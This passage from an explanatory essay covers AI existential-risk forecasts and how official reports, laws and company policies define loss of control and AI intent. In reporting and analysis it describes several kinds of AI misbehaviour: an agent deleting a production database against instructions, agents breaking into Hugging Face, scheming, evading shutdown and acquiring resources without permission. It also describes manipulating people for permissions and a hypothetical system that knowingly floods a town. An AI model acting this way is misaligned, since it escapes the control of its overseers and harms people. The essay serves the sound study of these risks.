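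Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% when organisers put a similar question to people attending a Harvard event on AI risk. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Wording also affects the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for AI that could do nearly everyone's job moved by more than 69 years depending on how the question described it.

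The newest forecasts come from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Between May and June 2026, researchers asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two possible futures.

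| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Current agents already do more than assist, but robots are far from that level at physical tasks. The estimates count only catastrophes that kill more than about 800 million people, so they leave out a takeover that kills no one.

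The public thought smaller disasters were less likely than the experts and superforecasters did. The median estimate of the chance that AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35% for the public, 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters.

Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't tell us whose long-term estimates to trust. In a 2022 tournament, experts estimated the existential risk from AI to be roughly ten times as high as superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

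In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

Few of these estimates isolate the risk from an AI that chooses to harm people. The 2023 question covered any AI cause, including a terrorist with an AI assistant. For smaller disasters, the 2026 panel most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) separates misuse, misalignment and the concentration of power in a few people's hands, but it groups AI taking power with AI causing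 mass harm. Carlsmith's estimate comes closest because it requires AI systems to seek power as part of a plan, but it leaves open whether they would kill anyone intentionally.

Kauk did ask about causes, but the respondents were 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and 88% of answers named rogue AI as the most likely main cause, ahead of misuse, careless organisations and competition to build AI. These answers are weak evidence for the missing figure because the models were trained on human writing that includes published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably aren't independent judgements.

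### Why optimists and pessimists disagree

People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% don't seem to differ mainly in how much they care about human survival. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that couldn't both be true.

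About 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, and 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about current facts, although 39% of the premises were. Values accounted for 11% of the disagreements.

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun argues that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after a mistake.

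Our chance of survival depends heavily on that second chance. Suppose AI has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would end humanity unless people recovered from it. If they never can, our chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they can recover from nine out of ten such failures, it rises to about 90%. LeCun relies on people's history of finding countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy answers that past failures were recoverable, so we can't infer from them what would happen after one that wasn't.

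LeCun makes several separate arguments, so his case can hold even if one of them is wrong. But he claims that AI catastrophes in general are manageable, so he needs an answer to each serious threat. A filter against manipulation, for example, wouldn't help much against an AI that broke into a power station.

Optimists on the podcast argued that there was no credible near-term route to superintelligence more often than they argued that a designed machine would lack the drives to harm us. The first argument gets weaker as AI improves, but the second could be true of even a very capable system. Podcast guests often left premises unstated, and the language models had to fill in at least one in about three-quarters of cases across all the topics studied.

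If the disagreement is mostly about causes and predictions, better evidence should help resolve it, though this may take a long time. In an earlier project, worried experts and sceptical forecasters studied the question together for months. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues say the discussions produced little agreement.

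### Whether the percentages are unscientific

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages like Hubinger's are "absolutely unscientific", Prothom Alo reports. Some people who give such percentages make similar criticisms. Hinton called such estimates "a wild guess", and Christiano says there is no quantitative model to consult and no set of similar past events to compare with.

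Critics of numerical estimates are right that nobody has measured this risk, and it would be silly to treat 10% and 12% as different findings. Similar estimates from people who read one another's work also shouldn't count as independent confirmation. But avoiding numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Carlsmith prefers rough figures to phrases such as "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 40%. A government that allows companies to build more powerful AI is also judging that the danger is low enough, whether or not it writes down a percentage.

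Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Terrorism is easier to price because there have been real attacks to study. Still, the exercise would make insurers state their assumptions, which others could then challenge.

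For some decisions, a very rough estimate is enough. No regulator would let an airliner take off with a 1% chance of crashing, so it wouldn't matter whether the figure was 1% or 10%. But the difference between 1% and one in a billion would matter a great deal, and some sceptics think the chance of AI destroying humanity is very small.

### Whether the alarm is hype

Sceptics also suspect that warnings of extinction help AI companies attract investors by making the technology sound powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to sell shares to the public when the September warnings appeared. Sceptics also suspect that the largest companies want regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. Critics raised similar suspicions about the 2023 statement because some of its signers kept funding the technology they were warning about. According to Infobae, the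 technology site Gizmodo said that some safety organisations also raise money more easily when the danger seems urgent, but that it would be cynical to think this was the only reason for their warnings.

These interests are a good reason to check what companies say, but they don't show that the warnings are false. An engineer who is paid to repair dams may still be right that one has a crack. The charge also fits some people less well, such as Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and so probably wasn't trying to promote its shares.

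Companies can also profit from denying the danger, since admitting that their product might kill everyone makes stricter laws more likely. LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, founded an AI company. An executive's percentage deserves little weight, whether high or low, if it comes without the reasoning behind it. With Carlsmith's estimate, readers can examine the premises and replace any number they think is wrong.

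## How official reports, laws and company rules treat deliberate harm by AI

Governments and companies have had to write rules for dangerous AI while experts still disagree about how likely the danger is. Each rule needs a definition of the danger, and under most definitions now in use, it makes little difference whether an AI chose the harm.

### Whose intention counts

The broadest comparison is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of 1,725 risks gathered from 74 documents. For the 1,480 risks described clearly enough to classify, it records whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it comes before or after the system goes into use. The documents name AI systems as the cause of 42% of the risks and humans as the cause of 38%. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%, and the remaining descriptions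 leave the intention unclear.

"Intentional" here broadly covers any harm that is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Of the four explanations for the reservoir flood, only the out-of-date river model makes it unintentional, because the system didn't expect a flood. The flood is intentional under the other three, including the one in which the system merely accepted the flood in order to sell electricity. Criminal law treats the man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money in a similar way.

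Slattery and colleagues adapted an older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, in which people could make an AI dangerous on purpose or by mistake, or the AI could become dangerous "independently". At first they classed all the independent cases as unintentional, so only people could intend harm. The final version allows an AI to cause harm intentionally too. They also replaced the word "actor" with "entity" after one expert objected that an AI isn't an actor, just as a gun isn't one when a person uses it to kill.

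The table shows how the documents describe five kinds of risk. It leaves out human mistakes and cases with an unclear cause or intention, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Kind of risk | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional | Human, intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against ours | 51% | 6% | 1% |
| AI having dangerous capabilities | 67% | 8% | 1% |
| AI lacking capability or robustness | 3% | 50% | 1% |
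| Several AIs interacting badly | 23% | 32% | 2% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 7% | 1% | 75% |

When the documents describe an AI with its own goals, they usually present the harm as expected. Another 17% of these descriptions blame the AI without making its intention clear. Intentional harm by an AI makes up only about 8% to 10% of all the risks, compared with about 23% for intentional harm by humans. The AI figure in the last row is low partly because the sorting places that row in a group called "Malicious actors & misuse".

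These percentages count descriptions, so a risk that ten documents copy from one another counts ten times. Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe each risk was. Their definition also doesn't specify who has to expect the outcome. One of their examples of an intentional risk is an AI programmed to deceive, where the programmer may be the only one who expects the outcome. So the 51% doesn't mean that half of these descriptions involve an AI choosing to do harm, let alone to destroy humanity.

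In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort harms to whole societies by the responsibility, expectations and intentions of the people who made the technology, not by the AI's intentions. If no single group is responsible for the technology, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". If one group is responsible, they then ask whether it expected the AI to have a major impact, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it meant to hurt anyone. They divide deliberate harm into weapons made by criminals and weapons made by states.

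Suppose the water company's system runs every reservoir in a country and floods all the towns below them. If the company expected the system to have a large impact but be safe, the harm counts as "worse than expected", whether the system miscalculated or intended to kill everyone. If the company knew about the danger and sold the system anyway, the harm counts as "willful indifference".

Critch and Russell based their scheme on accountability because it helps show which policies might work. A court can punish directors who ignored a warning, but nobody knows what it would mean to punish a reservoir system. The scheme also includes dangers that people would miss if they looked for a single culprit. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes, before people stepped in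 and reversed the damage.

Critch and Russell also imagine automated companies that trade among themselves until they have used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. This is an extreme version of gradual disempowerment. The systems running those companies might predict the result, but Critch and Russell's questions would not reveal this because they cover only the systems' creators.

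### Deliberate harm as a malfunction

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use requires a malicious person, so they discuss loss of control under malfunctions, next to the chapter on unreliable AI. An AI carefully planning human extinction would therefore count as a malfunction. This makes sense from the owner's point of view, because a machine that does something nobody wanted is faulty even if it does it well. But the label could mislead engineers who are used to fixing faults by making machines more capable.

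Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control. In passive loss of control, people give up control by relying on AI for decisions and other important functions. The distinction depends on what the AI does, so an AI could actively undermine control without wanting to hurt anyone.

They think three conditions would have to be present for active loss of control:

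- **Capability.** The system can do things that would undermine human control, such as carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it.
- **Propensity.** The system tends to use those capabilities in harmful ways.
- **Deployment environment.** People have put the system where it has, or can get, the access and opportunity to do harm.

The harm an AI system can do depends partly on its environment, which Bengio and colleagues divide into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI that would deliberately flood a town can't do so if it can only display the reservoir's water level on a screen. Similarly, a customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than an agent with access to a cloud computing account, even if the same model runs both.

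Of the three conditions, propensity is the closest to motive. It is a weaker requirement than the first item on RAND's list of what an AI would need to wipe out humanity, which was the aim of causing extinction. An AI could meet Bengio and colleagues' condition without that aim, for example if its goal was to finish a task and people kept interrupting it.

They give two possible sources of a harmful tendency. The first is human intent. A person might design or instruct an AI to undermine control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be freer, and people who have become attached to an AI might try to remove restrictions they think are wrong. The second, and the more common concern, is misalignment, which doesn't require any such person.

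But Bengio and colleagues describe misalignment in two ways. In their summary of the chapter, a misaligned system has goals that conflict with people's intentions, while in the chapter itself, it tends to behave in ways that conflict with them. The difference matters for the reservoir system with the bad river model. If it floods the town every spring, its behaviour conflicts with what the company wants, but its goal may be exactly the one the company chose.

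They define the relevant capabilities by behaviour too, and say that these definitions assume nothing about consciousness. Deception, for example, is behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". This lets researchers test for deception without first proving that a model has beliefs of its own. But taken literally, the definition would also cover a satnav whose old map keeps sending drivers to a closed bridge.

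Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and say it is still hard to decide how likely an AI must be to undermine control before precautions should be compulsory. By July, a related group was treating the problem as more immediate. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They regard behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of loss of control, and call for clear, practical red lines.

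### Three degrees of losing control

Other industries used the phrase "loss of control" long before AI researchers did. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found it applied to a car that turns away from its driver's intended path, an aircraft that leaves its flight path, and a nuclear chain reaction that leads to an explosion. These meanings were of limited help, partly because an AI, unlike a skidding car, might itself try to bring about the loss of control.

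The definitions written for AI also differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this arguably happens already. For example, one coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the database case because people regained control easily.

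Stix and colleagues also asked whether the 2025 wording covered cases in which people could regain control only with great difficulty. The 2026 edition resolves this by including cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly". The break-ins of summer 2026 fit the European definition fairly well, but would still fall outside the 2026 edition's definition because people did stop the agents.

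To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult but possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as when humanity becomes extinct.

They arrived at these by reading 130 works. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, where the damage is unusually easy to estimate because the loss is total.

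Money serves as their measure both of how bad an event is and of how hard it is to stop. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, adapted from an American government threshold for events of national importance. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in damage adds the same number of points. Extinction, at roughly $550 trillion, scores 100, and an event at the $1.4 billion line scores:

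100 × log(1.4 × 10⁹) ÷ log(5.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 62

The figure for extinction comes to about $69,000 per person alive. Suppose the reservoir flood kills 300 people and does $800 million of damage. At that rate, the deaths add only about $21 million, so the flood would count only as a deviation. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries aren't exact and invite others to find a better measure. A takeover that killed nobody would be even harder to classify, and they leave disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

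Stix and colleagues also distinguish disasters caused by misalignment from those caused by a "pure malfunction" that has nothing to do with misalignment. The flood caused by the old river model would be a pure malfunction, and the other three would presumably be cases of misalignment. The researchers think solving alignment wouldn't be enough, since nobody could guarantee that AI systems would never malfunction. They expect that as companies and governments give AI more important work and wider powers, society will reach a "state of vulnerability" in which either kind of failure could cause a loss of control.

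This is a good reason to plan for both, but a misaligned AI would be more dangerous because it could search for the weakest safeguard.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Since researchers don't yet understand AI systems' capabilities and tendencies well enough, they suggest limiting where companies use an AI, what it can access and what it may do. The water company could let its system recommend opening the gates but require an engineer to open them. This would help against a bad river model as much as against a hostile system, unless the hostile system could persuade the engineer. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate people into giving them more permissions.

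The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* focuses more on the goals an AI might have. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats, and proposes seven warning signs. One is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned. Others include acting to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Another sign, the gradual weakening of a model's good behaviour while it is in use, needn't involve any plan.

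The institute then grades the overall situation from level 0, with no signs, to level 5, where human controls have failed and people can do little to contain the harm. At level 1, the signs have appeared only in research. Level 4 involves measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to grade on this scale because it began in a test but did real damage to a company that had no part in the test.

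### The European code and California's law

The EU code requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. It describes loss of control in terms of what people can no longer do, so a company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its model has no intentions.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both sets of rules. The framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The flood that killed 300 people would meet the threshold for deaths, although it was only a deviation when measured in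 money.

A limit that applies to single incidents can miss harm spread across many of them. A hundred accidents that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths, but none would exceed a limit of 50 deaths. OpenAI's definition could still cover such cases, because its thresholds are only examples of severe harm.

OpenAI defines loss of control in almost the same words as the European code, but adds two kinds of conduct. The first is a model evading the controls of its developer or user. The second is a model doing something on its own initiative that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which is very close to the "hard AI crime" that Ashton borrowed from Abbott and Sarch.

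The reference to murder makes state of mind relevant again. Murder generally requires an intention to kill or to do serious harm, or an extreme disregard for human life. Someone who opened the gates knowing that the town would drown would probably be a murderer, but someone who opened them because an old chart showed that the channel would hold would not be, though they might be guilty of a lesser crime. To apply OpenAI's words to the reservoir system, investigators would have to find out what the system predicted.

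Theft raises the same difficulty. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took answers that didn't belong to them, which looks like theft, although the damage was far below the thresholds for severe harm. Mythos 5 is a harder case because a person who sincerely believed a break-in was part of a simulation might lack the intent the crime requires. The clause doesn't specify whether the imagined human shares the AI's mistaken beliefs.

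The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025 sponsored by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. In one of these scenarios, a system "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators". A system that goes against its programming or works beyond its intended scope would also qualify, so a simple bug could be enough.

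### The companies' own policies

The laws resemble the companies' rules partly because those rules helped inspire them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Later versions also explicitly addressed models' motives. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it had reduced them.

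In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but said it was becoming harder to be confident about such decisions. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic was required to examine a model's possible goals only once its capabilities reached the threshold. This order is sensible if a weak model with bad goals can do little harm, but a mistake in measuring capability could delay the examination of goals.

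Two weeks later, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, built around published safety goals and regular reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should. By late May the policy had reached version 3.3.

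OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for loss of control, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people. A model in the lowest tier can finish complex tasks but performs worse than an expert. One in the highest tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and can gain resources while people are trying to stop it. Because the tiers measure what a model can do, a model that would turn against people could be in the same tier as one that never would. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

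OpenAI also has an older set of rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI won't deploy it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At a "Critical" threshold, the company must have safeguards even during development. OpenAI describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), published after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

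Stix and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's 2025 policy as another example of a company assessing capabilities, in this case whether an AI system has abilities that could help it "undermine human control". The table compares the wording of these rules.

| Rule | Operative words | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | What people can no longer do |
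| Senate bill | "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | The model's conduct |
| OpenAI, legal framework | "evading the controls of a model developer or user" | The model's conduct |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 policy | "undermine human control" | What the model could do |
| Anthropic, policy before the February 2026 rewrite | "models pursuing misaligned goals" | What the model is trying to do |

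### What the rules gain and miss by leaving motive aside

A regulator can check whether a company was able to shut down its model, but can't easily check what the model intended. Anthropic studied its own models for months after the 2026 break-ins and couldn't determine what some of them had believed. If companies had to report an incident only when an AI had meant to cause harm, they could delay reporting for as long as the AI's intent was in dispute. People who deny that software can intend anything can also accept a rule based on outcomes.

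But losing control and choosing harm can happen separately. Suppose the water company lets its system open the gates without asking anyone. The system predicts that opening them will drown people in the town, and does it anyway to sell the electricity. It breaks no restriction and hides nothing, and an engineer switches it off the next morning with one button. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, nobody lost control. The European definition might apply if the drownings showed that the company couldn't reliably direct its system. OpenAI's clause about murder fits the case much better.

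A very powerful AI could do the same thing on a larger scale. If it killed everyone in a single permitted action, nobody would be left to find out whether people could have regained control. Rules about control therefore work better when an AI must first escape its restrictions than when people have already given it everything it needs.

An AI could also be out of control but harmless. For example, a program that copied itself between computers, used almost no power and never damaged anything might be impossible to remove. It would fit several of these definitions better than the example of the drowned town does. Regulators might still reasonably worry about it, because they couldn't be sure it would stay harmless.

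Knowing the motive is most useful for predicting what will happen next. If the old river model caused the flood, the company can check its other reservoirs for the same error. But if the system let the flood happen to make money, every other copy may do the same when the price is high enough. An incident report that recorded only the deaths and how long it took to shut the system down could look identical in both cases.

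Companies could add this information without having to prove what an AI wanted before reporting an incident. After a serious incident, they could preserve the system's records and replay its decision with one fact changed, much as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. For the reservoir, they could run Ward and colleagues' test by telling the system that the town was about to flood anyway. If the system then kept the gates shut, the company would need to check every other town that draws water from one of its reservoirs.
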